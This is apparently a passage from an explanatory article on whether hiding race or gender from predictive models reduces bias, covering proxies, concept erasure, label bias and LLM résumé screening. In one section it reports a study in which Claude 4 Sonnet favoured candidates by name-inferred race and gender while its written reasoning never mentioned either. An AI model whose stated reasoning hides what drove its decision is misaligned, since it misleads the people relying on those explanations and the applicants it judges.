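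*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) applied a method called AEquity to the same choice of target (total costs, avoidable costs or chronic conditions). According to the study, a sample of 1,024 patients, balanced by race and making up 3% of the available data, was enough to find the target that minimised the bias. A developer could run such a check before training the full model, but would need to know the patients' race.

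Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US health programme for older people, also uses spending as a proxy for need. It accounts for more than $450 billion a year, according to Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (2025). An algorithm determines what the government pays each plan. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reported that these payments follow past spending patterns, which are partly the result of poor access and missed diagnoses. Researchers used the claims of more than 4.3 million people to test two changes, both of which depend on data about group membership. One changed the formula to meet spending targets for particular racial and ethnic groups, and the other adjusted the payments afterwards.

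The law has moved in two directions. A federal rule, reproduced in its early 2026 version in CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, bans health providers from discriminating through these tools. It also requires reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or certain other characteristics. An algorithm that leaves out race would not count as having a race input, although the one in the 2019 study did use age and sex. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) reports that the US health department issued a final rule in 2026 that eliminates disparate impact, the standard that most naturally applies to a model that never receives race, as a way to determine discrimination.

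### Measuring what the features reveal

To train a second model that predicts the group from the features, as Ceccon and colleagues did, a developer needs group data for at least a sample of people.

The result is easy to misread, especially if the developer reports it as accuracy, the proportion of correct guesses. If a group makes up 11% of the data, a model that always answers "not a member" is right 89% of the time without having learned anything. Even with groups of equal size, accuracy doesn't determine how much bias can return. In the firm, guessing gender from support experience is right 80% of the time, and the blind model keeps 36% of the managers' bias in its group gap. If the files instead revealed gender completely for half the staff and allowed guesses that were 60% accurate for the other half, accuracy would again be 80%, but R² would be 0.52, so more than half of the bias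 would survive.

A low score may only mean that the second model was too weak to find a pattern in the features that a large scoring model might still find. The second model should therefore be at least as flexible as the scoring model, and the developer should test it on people it was not trained on.

A high score doesn't show that the scoring model is biased, because the blind model's deduction is b·π(x), which is zero when b is zero, however well the files reveal gender. A low score doesn't rule out every problem either. If the feature itself is mismeasured for one group, as with health care spending, a model can reproduce the error even if it predicts group membership poorly.

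Some organisations have no group data and guess people's groups instead. Wang and colleagues warn that a weak proxy can make bias look smaller or larger than it is, and both can happen in the same firm. Suppose support experience has no value of its own, as in the original example, and an auditor counts everyone who has it as a woman and everyone else as a man. The real gap in ratings is 10 points, but the auditor measures only 6 because some men and women are misclassified. The blind model's scores have a real gap of 3.6 points, but the auditor again measures 6, because the model scores people using the same feature the auditor uses to classify them.

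### Dropping proxies

After hiding the group, the obvious next step is to hide the features that reveal it. Ceccon and colleagues removed such features one at a time and found that this works up to a point.

Dropping those features also discards the information they carry about the true outcome. In the version where support experience is worth 4 points, keeping it in the blind model leaves a false penalty of 6 points, while dropping it loses a real advantage of 4, so dropping it brings the scores closer to true performance. If the experience were worth 8 points, dropping it would make the scores less accurate. With one feature, dropping it helps if its real value, |β|, is smaller than its false penalty, b|δ|. A firm can estimate δ from its files, but it can't determine β or b from the ratings alone.

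*Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* describes a compromise that uses a probabilistic model to find the features independent of the group, which are safe to keep unchanged. For each remaining feature, the method estimates what the group contributes and removes that part. On a German dataset of credit applicants, this reduced the difference in treatment between men and women compared with only leaving out sex, with very little effect on accuracy.

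Subtracting the same amount for everyone in a group can be unfair to people at the extremes. An alternative in the same work matches people by their rank within their own group, so that someone at the tenth percentile of one group is treated the same as someone at the tenth percentile of the other. In data on law school applicants, matching by rank underestimated the exam scores of Black applicants at the bottom of the distribution by about a fifth less, on average, than subtraction did. Both methods require knowing each person's group to adjust the features. They also assume that the group difference in a feature should be removed. If women in the firm really had more useful experience than men, the adjustment would erase that difference.

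### Training against an adversary

Dropping features one by one can be hard, particularly in text, where thousands of words may each reveal a little about group membership. A neural network first turns its input into an internal representation, a list of numbers, and then predicts from it. A developer can instead try to remove information about the group from this representation and leave the input unchanged.

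In adversarial training, one part of the network, the encoder g, produces the representation g(X). A predictor h uses it to predict the recorded target, while a separate network a, the adversary, uses it to guess the group. Training looks for

min over g and h, max over a, of E[L(h(g(X)), Y′)] − λ·E[L(a(g(X)), A)],

where L measures prediction error. The adversary tries to make its own error small. The encoder and predictor try to make the error on the target small and the adversary's error large. The number λ sets how much the encoder sacrifices to defeat the adversary, and at zero this is ordinary training. In practice, as Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *BLIND*, note, developers reverse the gradients that come from the adversary. A gradient is the signal that tells each part of a network how to change, so reversing it makes the encoder change in whatever way hurts the adversary most.

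Successful adversarial training shows only that the adversary trained alongside the encoder can't predict group membership from the encoder's output. To check whether the information is still there, a developer has to freeze the encoder and train a new classifier, preferably a stronger one, to predict group membership from that output.

The two goals conflict whenever the group is correlated with the recorded target. If the scores contain no information about gender, they must have the same average for men and women. Suppose women's average rating is D points below men's, and women make up a proportion p of the staff. Then no such scores can have a mean squared error against the ratings below

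p(1 − p)·D².

The bound comes from choosing the single average that minimizes the mean squared error across both groups. With equal numbers of men and women and a gap of 10 points, the minimum is 25, whereas a model that sees group membership has no such minimum.

In the original worked example, where support experience has no real value, removing all trace of gender means subtracting 5 points from everyone's score. Compared with the blind model that keeps support experience, this raises the error against the expected ratings from 16 to 25 but lowers the error against true performance from 34 to 25. If the gap in ratings reflected a real gap in performance, removing all trace of gender would make the scores less accurate about performance too.

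Removal can also destroy useful information. When support experience is worth 4 points, an encoder that must hide gender completely also has to discard the experience, because that experience is the only clue to gender in the file.

### Erasing a direction

Concept erasure changes the representations inside a network that has already been trained. Many networks represent a concept such as gender roughly as a direction, and moving a representation along that direction makes it more "female" or more "male". Erasure deletes the direction, which should remove the concept from the representation.

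A method called INLP does this in rounds. It trains a linear classifier, which guesses the group from a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. The weights point in some direction w, scaled here to length 1. INLP then replaces each representation z with

z − (w·z)w,

so that all representations have the same value, zero, along w. It trains another classifier on the result, removes that direction as well, and continues. RLACE, a later method, instead looks for a projection that leaves even the best linear classifier with as little as possible to use. Another method, LEACE, relies on the fact that linear erasure is complete when the two groups have the same average representation.

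Features can still reveal group membership when both groups have the same averages. Suppose every woman has the value 0 along some direction, while half the men have −1 and half have +1. Both averages are zero, so a logistic regression on that value learns nothing about gender, but squaring the value identifies everyone's gender. Later layers of a network could compute something like the square.

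Orgad and Belinkov tested INLP and RLACE on two text models, BERT and DeBERTa. One task was to predict the sentiment of tweets, with emojis as the recorded target. Dialect stood in for race, and each tweet was labelled as African American English or mainstream US English based on its author's location. The gap in the table summarises the difference between the two groups' true positive rates across the sentiment labels. The last row is their own method, which gives a training example less weight when a second model can easily tell the writer's group from the example's representation.

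| Method | BERT accuracy | BERT gap | DeBERTa accuracy | DeBERTa gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 77.9% | 0.267 | 77.5% | 0.270 |
| INLP | 75.6% | 0.196 | 63.3% | 0.086 |
| RLACE | 73.5% | 0.142 | 74.8% | 0.168 |
| Less weight on revealing examples | 76.2% | 0.124 | 76.6% | 0.177 |

INLP removed more than two-thirds of DeBERTa's gap but lowered the model's accuracy by 14 points. The test contained equal numbers of tweets from each group for every sentiment, so knowing the group could not help a model predict sentiment. Accuracy probably fell because the erased directions also contained other useful information.

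The second task was to predict people's occupations from online biographies. Here the researchers also tried plain blinding, deleting names and words such as "she" and "Mr". BERT's gap between men and women fell from 0.136 to 0.123, and DeBERTa's from 0.134 to 0.107, so 80% to 90% of the gap remained. Accuracy hardly changed. The two erasure methods did no better at reducing the gap, leaving it between 0.122 and 0.131. Clues to gender in the rest of a biography are evidently harder to remove than names, and a linear method may miss some of them.

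### Language models that screen applicants

Employers now use large language models to read applications, often by giving the model a résumé and asking whether to interview the applicant. These models have not necessarily been trained on the employer's past ratings, so a group gap in their answers may be unrelated to label bias in the firm. But the same problem arises when group membership is hidden from them, because a résumé contains many other clues to it.

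*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compared groups by impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. US regulators traditionally treat a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as a warning sign. GPT-4o selected men and women at almost equal rates but still had a large racial gap. For combinations of race and gender, every general-purpose language model had at least one ratio below 0.8. Match Score, the purpose-built hiring model that the study favours, had ratios of about 0.91 or higher. Removing one group difference evidently does not remove another. But the ratios alone cannot show whether a model treats equally qualified people differently, because the applicants in each group may differ.

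Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, avoided that difficulty by giving models pairs of résumés that differed only in names and pronouns. Any systematic difference in the answers must come from the group that the names suggest. They told the models in four ways not to discriminate, which amounts to asking them to ignore group membership.

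The instructions worked in simple tests, where the four open models tested had racial gaps in interview rates of less than about 2 percentage points. Then the researchers added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture. Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when the details were about Meta. All these models now have successors.

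The gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men in every model and setting where a bias appeared. They stayed about as large when the researchers deleted the passages on diversity from Meta's description. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap at first, but the gap returned when the researchers told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

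In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet chose to interview Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often, and its decision on 63 résumés changed with the name. Its written reasoning for those résumés never mentioned race or gender, so reading it did not reveal the problem. For the same career, the model described a Black woman's experience as transferable and rejected a white man partly for lacking experience at modern technology companies.

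Removing names would not have been enough either. The researchers added one line to anonymous résumés, saying that the candidate belonged to the alumni technology network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. A college also suggests other things, such as prestige, so this alone doesn't prove that the models were inferring race. The better evidence is that the gap shrank greatly when the researchers erased a race direction they had found using quite different texts.

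They found the directions with short artificial scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending, in which names, pronouns or explicit statements indicated the person's group. At each layer of the network, the procedure was as follows:

1. Average the network's internal representations over texts about one group, giving r₊, and over texts about the other, giving r₋.
2. Subtract r₋ from r₊, divide each number by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This is the direction w.
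3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction, c = ½(r₊·w + r₋·w).
4. While the model reads a résumé, replace every representation v with v − (v·w − c)w.

If texts about men average 3 along the gender direction and texts about women average 1, Karvonen and Marks would set every representation's value along that direction to the midpoint, 2, while INLP would set it to 0. They preferred the midpoint because zero can be an abnormal value for a network, and setting the directions to zero left some models unable to give valid answers.

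The edit requires access to the network's internals, so they could apply it only to the four open models. It reduced the racial gaps with Meta's details from as much as 11 points to nearly zero. In two harder tests, one with the college line and the other with General Motors' details and a very selective employer, gaps of up to 7.6 points fell to below 2.5. Across all the tests, the remaining gaps were typically under 1 point. Karvonen and Marks report that earlier work by Nguyen and Tan (2025) roughly halved racial bias in two smaller models by erasing a set of directions, but that the method generalized poorly to differently worded prompts.

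To see what else the edit changed, the researchers gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and compared overall interview rates in the realistic setting.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
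| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The edit reduced general knowledge little except in Gemma-3 12B, whose interview rate also rose by 13.5 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of the bias, but closing a 10-point gap by raising the lower group would increase the overall rate by only about 5 points. The edit seems to have made this model more lenient in general. MMLU doesn't measure whether that improved or worsened its choice of candidates. Measuring that would require a record of how well the people it selected later did the job.

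## What hiding the group costs or gains in accuracy

People who build predictive models usually give them every input available. If an input helps predict the target, training uses it, and if it doesn't, training gives it little weight. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues call this the "kitchen sink" approach. Its supporters accept any input that helps predict the outcome, whether or not it causes the outcome, so they would include group membership as well as years of service. By this reasoning, hiding the group can only make a model less accurate.

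Some researchers think hiding the group can also make a model less fair. *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting with all the variables, including sensitive ones, so that the model doesn't overlook patterns among minorities. This recommendation assumes a dataset that represents reality as completely as possible, which a firm whose managers underrate women doesn't have.

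### The cost on the recorded target

For predicting the ratings themselves, the usual view is correct. With enough data, the blind model's mean squared error against the ratings is higher than the aware model's by

C = E[Var(E[Y′ | X, A] | X)].

The innermost part, E[Y′ | X, A], is the aware model's score. Among employees with identical files, that score can differ only between men and women, and the variance measures how much it differs. The outer E averages this variance over all the files. The formula comes from the law of total variance. The variation in ratings among people with the same file equals the variation within each gender plus the variation between the two genders' averages. Unlike the blind model, the aware model can predict the variation between the averages.

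With two groups the formula becomes more concrete. Let Δ′(x) be men's average rating minus women's among employees with features x, and let π(x) again be the proportion of women among them. Then

C = E[π(X)·(1 − π(X))·Δ′(X)²].

In the worked example, the gap is 10 points in every file, and women make up either 80% or 20% of the people who share a given file, so C is 0.8 × 0.2 × 100 = 16, as before. With the same gap, C would be 25 if women made up half of the people sharing each file, 9 if they made up a tenth, and 0 if the files revealed gender completely. The formula squares the gap, so C is at most 1 when the gap is two points.

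Even an increase of 16 in mean squared error can be hard to notice. If ratings typically differ from the aware model's predictions by 12 points, its mean squared error is 144. Hiding gender raises that to 160, which makes the typical error about 12.6 points. These figures are for ideal models. In a small dataset, an extra input can also lead a model to fit coincidences, so a real blind model sometimes predicts even the recorded target better than an aware one does.

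### When the model with less information is more accurate

C measures only how well the models predict ratings. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove what happens when the test is the true outcome instead. Their theorem covers any feature, or set of features, that a designer might leave out. For the group, it gives

aware model's error − blind model's error = C − 2K,

where both errors are mean squared errors against Y, and

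K = E[Cov(E[Y′ | X, A], Y | X)].

K is positive if, among people with identical features, those with higher aware scores also tend to have better true outcomes. If K is zero or negative, the blind model predicts true outcomes more accurately, by at least C. The blind model is still more accurate if K is positive but less than half of C.

The proof starts from the fact that averaging the aware scores of everyone with the same features gives the blind score. The aware model in effect starts from the blind score and moves some people up and others down. The squared error of any score expands to E[score²] − 2E[score × Y] + E[Y²]. Moving people up and down raises the first term by C, changes the middle term by −2K, and leaves the last term the same. Spreading the scores out therefore always adds C to the error, and the aware model makes up for this only if it moves people in the right direction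 often enough that 2K is at least C.

The ten employees with identical files all have a true performance of 70, and the blind model scores them all at 67. The aware model scores the seven men at 70 and the three women at 60, so its scores have a variance of 21. Since everyone's true performance is the same, its covariance with the scores is zero, and the aware model's error should be 21 higher than the blind model's. The actual errors are 30 for the aware model and 9 for the blind model, a difference of 21.

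If the groups really differ, write Δ(x) for the true gap in performance between men and women with features x. The difference between the models is then

E[π(X)·(1 − π(X))·Δ′(X)·(Δ′(X) − 2Δ(X))].

If both gaps are the same in every file, this reduces to the earlier result that hiding gender makes the scores more accurate when bias accounts for more than half of the gap in ratings. The firm only has to judge whether bias accounts for more than half, which is easier than measuring it exactly.

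### The sign condition and its converse

A corollary gives a simpler test for leaving out a single feature when the full model adds the same amount for each unit of that feature, whatever the person's other features. A flat ten-point deduction for women is one example. Leaving the feature out then brings predictions closer to the truth if, given the other features, it is on average unrelated to the true outcome. It also helps if the feature is related to the true outcome in one direction and to the recorded target in the other.

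Hiding gender would therefore certainly help if women got lower ratings than men with the same files but did equally good or better work. If women's work were slightly worse, the corollary wouldn't apply, although the full equation could still favour the blind model. A designer can calculate how the feature relates to the recorded target from the data, but usually has to assume how it relates to the true outcome.

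The conventional advice holds when the error in the recorded target is independent of every input, including the one that might be hidden. In the preprint, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues write the recorded target as Y′ = Y + S, where S is this error. S adds the same constant to both models' predictions, so it doesn't affect the comparison, and the model with more information predicts Y at least as well. In the terms above, K equals C, and the aware model is more accurate by C. S doesn't have to average zero, so if managers rated everyone five points too low, that error would not give the firm a reason to hide gender.

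### Neighbourhood and arrests

None of the tests by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues hides only group membership. The first removes neighbourhood from a model that predicts arrests as a stand-in for crime. The same conduct leads to more arrests where the police patrol more heavily.

The researchers simulate people with three characteristics: how heavily the police patrol their neighbourhood, their conduct, and their arrests. Conduct and arrests each have a past and a future value, and all the variables have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In both periods,

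conduct = β × policing + other causes

arrests = α × policing + γ × conduct + chance.

The other causes of conduct persist over time, with a covariance of δ between the two periods. The researchers set α, γ and δ to 0.4 and vary β, the correlation between policing and conduct. One model predicts future arrests from past arrests alone, while the other also uses neighbourhood.

If two people have the same number of past arrests but only one lives in a heavily policed area, that person has probably committed fewer crimes, because each crime there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If neighbourhood has little effect on conduct, that person will probably also commit fewer crimes in future, but is still more likely to be arrested again. A model that includes neighbourhood correctly gives this person a higher chance of arrest, but using that score to predict crime would rank the two people in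 the wrong order.

In the preprint's formulas, when β is zero, the covariance of policing, given past arrests, is 0.31 with future arrests and −0.064 with future conduct. The signs are opposite, as the corollary requires. The covariance with conduct turns positive when β reaches about 0.09, but under the full equation, the model without neighbourhood predicts conduct better until β is about 0.38. So neighbourhood can be a moderately good clue to conduct and still make a model trained on arrests worse at predicting it.

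For a more realistic test, the researchers used 25,918 felony arrests of Black and non-Hispanic white people in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. The smaller model predicted rearrest from age and the number of past arrests. The larger one also used whether the arrest took place in a police district with disproportionately many arrests. Nobody knows which of these people committed further crimes, so the researchers simulated that, giving each person a probability of

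logit⁻¹(−1 − age/100 + past arrests/2 + ρZ),

where Z is 1 for a high-policing district and logit⁻¹ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For example, a 30-year-old with two past arrests has a 43% chance of reoffending outside such a district. Inside one, the chance is 31% if ρ is −0.5.

The smaller model was better at telling future offenders from others when ρ was negative, and the larger model was better when ρ was sufficiently positive. The ages, arrest histories and rearrests are real, but the researchers chose ρ, the relationship that determines which model does better. A court therefore can't learn from this test whether to use neighbourhood, only which belief about crime and policing would justify leaving it out.

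### Health-care spending

The third test did not need an invented outcome because the data released with the 2019 study of the US health algorithm include both spending and illness. To protect patients' privacy, the released variables are synthetic copies that preserve the statistical patterns of the originals. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict the next year's spending. The larger model used 150 predictors, covering current health, past spending, and the patient's age, sex and race. The smaller model used only the 128 that measured current health.

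They then ranked patients by each model's score and counted how many of the top-ranked patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year. However many places the programme had, the smaller model selected more of these high-need patients. It also selected more Black patients.

The smaller model left out 22 predictors, including race and also past spending, which carries the same distortion as the target. Because they were removed together, we can't tell from this comparison what hiding race alone would do. The original commercial algorithm already left race out and was still biased, and the gain may come mostly from removing past spending.

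### An admissions test with added bias

The theorem gives no procedure for choosing which features to drop, as Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) point out in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*. They keep only the features that experts consider relevant. They tested this approach on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20.

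The researchers treated the officers' scores as the truth, then added a random amount to men's scores and subtracted a random amount from women's. The average amount, b, ranged from 0 to 2.5 points. At 2.5, the change lowered women's scores by an average of five points relative to men's. The researchers then trained several models on the altered scores without giving any of them gender as an input. One model used embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a language model computes from text. Another used 396 measures that the researchers developed with admissions staff, such as grades in particular courses, work history and the strength of recommendations. A third used both.

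The two models with embeddings predicted the altered scores better than the model with only the 396 chosen measures, but predicted the original scores worse, because the embeddings revealed gender almost perfectly (AUC 99.6%). At the largest bias, admitting the top 20% of students by the embedding model's scores would have admitted almost no women. Using the scores from the model with only the chosen measures would have admitted a stable proportion of women at every level of bias, and the most qualified students by the original scores.

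This is strong evidence that the reversal can happen with real application files, but the setting favours the chosen measures. The officers based their scores largely on the same kinds of information as those measures, so little else in an application could help predict the true scores. An employer with a poorer list of relevant qualities would lose more accuracy by discarding the rest of the file.

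One result with no added bias is evidence that hiding gender can reduce accuracy. When the researchers changed names, pronouns and similar clues from female to male, the embedding model's score fell by 0.67 points on average. They suggest that the embeddings had missed some qualities that mattered to the officers and were more common among women, so the model used gender as a substitute. The model that also had the 396 measures showed almost no such preference. Gender can therefore improve a model's accuracy because its other inputs are poor, and with better inputs, hiding gender reduces accuracy less. Isley and colleagues accept that in other settings, including some in medicine, group membership remains useful and excluding it reduces accuracy.

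### Small losses and large changes in selection

Höltgen and Oliver give a different argument for hiding the group. They find that doing so often barely lowers accuracy, even on the recorded target, but greatly changes who gets selected.

Part of the explanation is how logistic regression, a common model for yes/no outcomes, uses group membership. The model converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability along an S-shaped curve. Group membership adds the same amount to the sum for everyone in the group, but that amount changes the probability most near 50%, where the curve is steepest. An amount that raises a 90% chance to 95% also raises a 50% chance to 68%. A coefficient that fits the average difference between two groups can therefore produce a much larger difference near a 50% cut-off.

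They illustrate this with census data from New York, predicting whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year from education and sex. The aware model selected men with an associate's degree, which usually takes two years, but women only if they had a master's degree. The blind model used a single cut-off for both sexes, between those two degrees.

| Model | Accuracy | Men selected | Women selected |
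|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, aware | 70.0% | 47.7% | 21.2% |
| Logistic regression, blind | 69.9% | 38.9% | 44.9% |
| Boosted trees, aware | 70.3% | 38.9% | 21.2% |

Hiding sex changed the decision for a large share of the women and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. It also reversed the gap, because more of the women had advanced degrees. The last row comes from gradient-boosted trees, a more flexible method that combines many small decision trees and isn't limited to adding one fixed amount for each group. Its gap was about 18 points, compared with 26.5 for the aware logistic regression, so the regression's single coefficient for sex accounts for only part of the gap.

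Accuracy can stay the same through so many changed decisions because people near a cut-off are almost as likely to fall on one side as the other. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 52% chance of earning above the line. Selecting all of them is right 520 times, and rejecting all of them is right 480 times, so reversing every decision adds only 40 errors. Höltgen and Oliver prove a general limit on how far two models of similar accuracy can disagree, which depends on how many people have chances close to 50%. If everyone's chance were either 48% or 52%, a model could differ from the best possible one on a quarter of all decisions and lose only one percentage point of accuracy.

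They tested this with larger sets of inputs on three datasets, covering US income, US employment, and the job prospects of unemployed people in Switzerland. The US datasets have more than a million records each, and the Swiss one has 69,372. For each dataset, they trained logistic regressions and boosted trees with and without a group attribute, which was sex or race in the US data and gender or citizenship in the Swiss data. Hiding the attribute never lowered accuracy by as much as 1%, and sometimes raised it. It reduced the gap in selection rates by roughly 15% to 80%, and by around 20% for race in the US data.

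Accuracy depended more on the choice of method than on whether the group was included. In the income data with sex as an input, boosted trees were right 82.1% of the time and logistic regression 77.4%. Choosing logistic regression for its simplicity therefore lowers accuracy by 4.7 percentage points, far more than hiding sex would.

### Deciding who gets job training

Höltgen and Oliver also apply their argument to a system that Austria's employment service planned to use. The system would sort job seekers by their chance of finding work and offer expensive training only to those in the middle. A published version of the model lowered women's scores for being women and lowered them again if they had care duties, which did not affect men's scores. It put 5% of women and 3% of men in the group with the worst prospects, who would not be offered the training. Defenders replied that the model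 reflected people's real chances in the labour market. Legal and political disputes delayed the system, and as of 2025 Austria had not put it into use.

The researchers had no access to the Austrian data, so they built a similar system from the Swiss records. Their models predicted whether someone would work for at least 6 of the next 24 months, and put people with less than a 25% chance in the lowest group. AUC here measures how well a model separates the people who found enough work from those who didn't.

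| Model | Men in the lowest group | Women in the lowest group | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, aware | 1.6% | 2.2% | 0.680 |
| Logistic regression, blind | 1.7% | 2.0% | 0.680 |
| Boosted trees, aware | 3.9% | 8.3% | 0.700 |
| Boosted trees, blind | 4.5% | 6.1% | 0.697 |

Hiding gender cut the boosted trees' gap from 4.4 percentage points to 1.6, with hardly any loss in AUC. For the logistic regression, nearly all the change is too small to matter in practice. It is unclear whether the women who moved out of the lowest group would benefit from training. The Austrian design assumed that people with middling prospects benefit most. Höltgen and Oliver doubt this assumption, and it can't be tested by predicting who will find work anyway.

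Their measure of accuracy compares predictions with the recorded target, a limitation that applies throughout this subject. In the New York example that target is income, which the census measures reasonably well. But if an employer used income as a measure of ability, any underpayment of women would make them look less able, and 70% accuracy on income would be little evidence of accuracy on ability. When the groups don't truly differ, hiding the group lowers squared error on the true target by the same amount that it raises squared error on the recorded one, so a small loss on the recorded target comes with only a small gain on the true one.

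Their measure of fairness is the difference in selection rates, so a model that selects more women counts as fairer as long as men are still selected at a higher rate, whether or not it selects the right women. They also didn't compare hiding the group with other remedies, such as different cut-offs for each group. They don't recommend hiding the group by default, and advise designers to try the model both with and without group membership where possible.

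### Where the two sides disagree

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that a decision maker should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using group membership if it helps, and then apply the same threshold to everyone. Women are typically less likely to commit a violent crime than men with similar criminal histories. A score that ignores gender can therefore overstate women's risk and lead judges to treat them too harshly. For this reason, some US jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, use separate risk tools for men and women.

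People can also discriminate on purpose by leaving out information. A bank that wanted to avoid lending to minorities could score applicants by neighbourhood and ignore their incomes and credit histories. Even if the scores matched each neighbourhood's average default rate, the bank could turn away creditworthy people in poorer areas. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in an expanded version of the work under the same title, conclude that designers should judge an algorithm by its consequences rather than by formal rules such as blindness. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues reach a similar view from the example of diabetes screening.

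This argument and the kitchen-sink theorem, both co-authored by Sharad Goel, conflict less than they seem to. Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend group-specific models "when labels are accurately measured". In that case Y′ equals Y, K equals C, and the theorem also favours the aware model. They treat label bias as a separate problem with no easy solution, and suggest choosing a target less prone to it, such as arrests for violent crime instead of minor offences. The remaining dispute is over how often the recorded target is good enough. Someone who trusts arrest records for violent crime will want gender in the model, while someone who thinks the police treat men and women differently for the same violence may not.

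Höltgen and Oliver disagree more fundamentally with Corbett-Davies and Goel, who expect selection rates to differ whenever the groups' risks differ and regard forcing the rates together as a source of harm. Höltgen and Oliver assume that a smaller difference is often desirable if it reduces accuracy only slightly. They also doubt that a model's outputs are "true" probabilities, since equally accurate models can produce different outputs for the same person. The New York example supports this doubt, because the two aware models set the cutoff for men at different levels of education.

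But a small average loss in accuracy can still matter to the people it affects. Across 100,000 decisions, a drop of half a percentage point means 500 more errors, and the overall figure doesn't show whether they fall on one group. If a risk score hid sex, the errors would mostly be overestimates for women and underestimates for men. A designer who relies on the finding that hiding the group lowers accuracy only slightly should check the errors separately for each group.

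Better data could settle some of these disputes. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small sample when doing so for everyone would be too expensive. The firm could ask outside assessors to judge the work of a few hundred employees without knowing their gender or their managers' ratings. That might be too few to train a model, but it could be enough to compare the aware and blind models' errors using the assessors' judgments instead of the ratings. If no such sample is possible, the researchers suggest simulating the true outcome under a wide range of plausible assumptions, as they did with the felony cases, to see whether the choice of inputs depends on those assumptions.

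## Group differences that a blind model cannot correct

Even if the firm collects its outside assessments and trains on them, so that the target is correct, a blind model can still misjudge people, because the same entry in a file may mean one thing for men and another for women. A blind model has to average the two meanings, which an aware model can learn separately.

### A test that reads one group low

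A company tests applicants whose true ability is either 60 or 70. Both levels are equally common in each of two equal-sized groups. Group 0's scores are correct, but everyone in group 1 scores ten points too low, perhaps because they take the test in a second language. A score of 60 can therefore come from a member of group 0 with an ability of 60 or a member of group 1 with an ability of 70.

Suppose the company can train on true ability. The aware model learns to add ten points to group 1's test scores, so its predictions are exact. The blind model predicts 65 for everyone who scores 60, because half of them have an ability of 60 and half have an ability of 70.

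| Applicant | Test score | True ability | Aware model, true target | Blind model, true target | Either model, biased target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, weaker | 60 | 60 | 60 | 65 | 60 |
| Group 0, stronger | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Group 1, weaker | 50 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Group 1, stronger | 60 | 70 | 70 | 65 | 60 |

The blind model's scores average 67.5 for group 0 and 62.5 for group 1, even though the groups have equal ability and prejudice did not affect the target.

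If the file also recorded each applicant's first language, and this were a perfect proxy for group, the blind model could learn the ten-point correction and become exact. A developer who removed that feature to keep the group hidden would bring back the five-point gap.

In the last column, the recorded target has the same ten-point bias as the test, for instance because supervisors also mark down people who are less fluent. The target then equals the test score for every applicant, so both models output the test score and the gap is the full ten points. Hiding the group changes nothing, even though a score of 60 provides no information about anyone's group.

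The earlier rule, that a blind model keeps a share R² of the bias in the target, accounts for only half of this gap. Scores of 50 and 70 reveal the group, which makes R² equal to 0.5, so the target contributes five points. The test contributes the other five, just as it did when the target was correct. The rule doesn't cover those five points because it is based on the assumption that people with the same features are equally good on average, which is false here.

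An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem. Both models predict the biased scores with zero error, so a data scientist might conclude that group membership is irrelevant.

### Who bears the error

Write m₀(x) and m₁(x) for the average true outcome of each group's members with features x, and π(x) for group 1's share of the people with those features. A blind model trained on the true outcome underrates group 1 by

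(1 − π(x))·(m₁(x) − m₀(x))

and overrates group 0 by π(x)·(m₁(x) − m₀(x)). The smaller group therefore has the larger error per person. If group 1 made up only a tenth of the applicants, the blind model would predict 61 for a test score of 60. That is one point too high for the members of group 0 and nine points too low for the members of group 1.

Corbett-Davies and Goel pointed out that women in the criminal courts reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a model that is blind to sex overstates women's risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 45% of men and 30% of women with a certain record would reoffend, and that women are a fifth of the defendants with that record. A blind model gives all of these defendants a risk of 42%, which is 12 points too high for the women and 3 points too low for the men. A judge who detains people with a risk above 40% would detain these women,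 though their true risk is well below that.

### College admissions

In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue that the idea of making an algorithm fair by blinding it to race is misleading and may do harm. Their main claim is that "a preference for fairness should not change the choice of estimator".

A college may want students who will earn good grades and also want to admit more Black students. However many it admits from each group, it will want those likely to earn the best grades, so it needs the most accurate ranking within each group. Its wish for a more diverse class affects only how far down each ranking it goes, for example through different cut-offs. A model that sees race can use the same test score differently for Black and white applicants, so with enough data it ranks each group at least as accurately as a blind model does.

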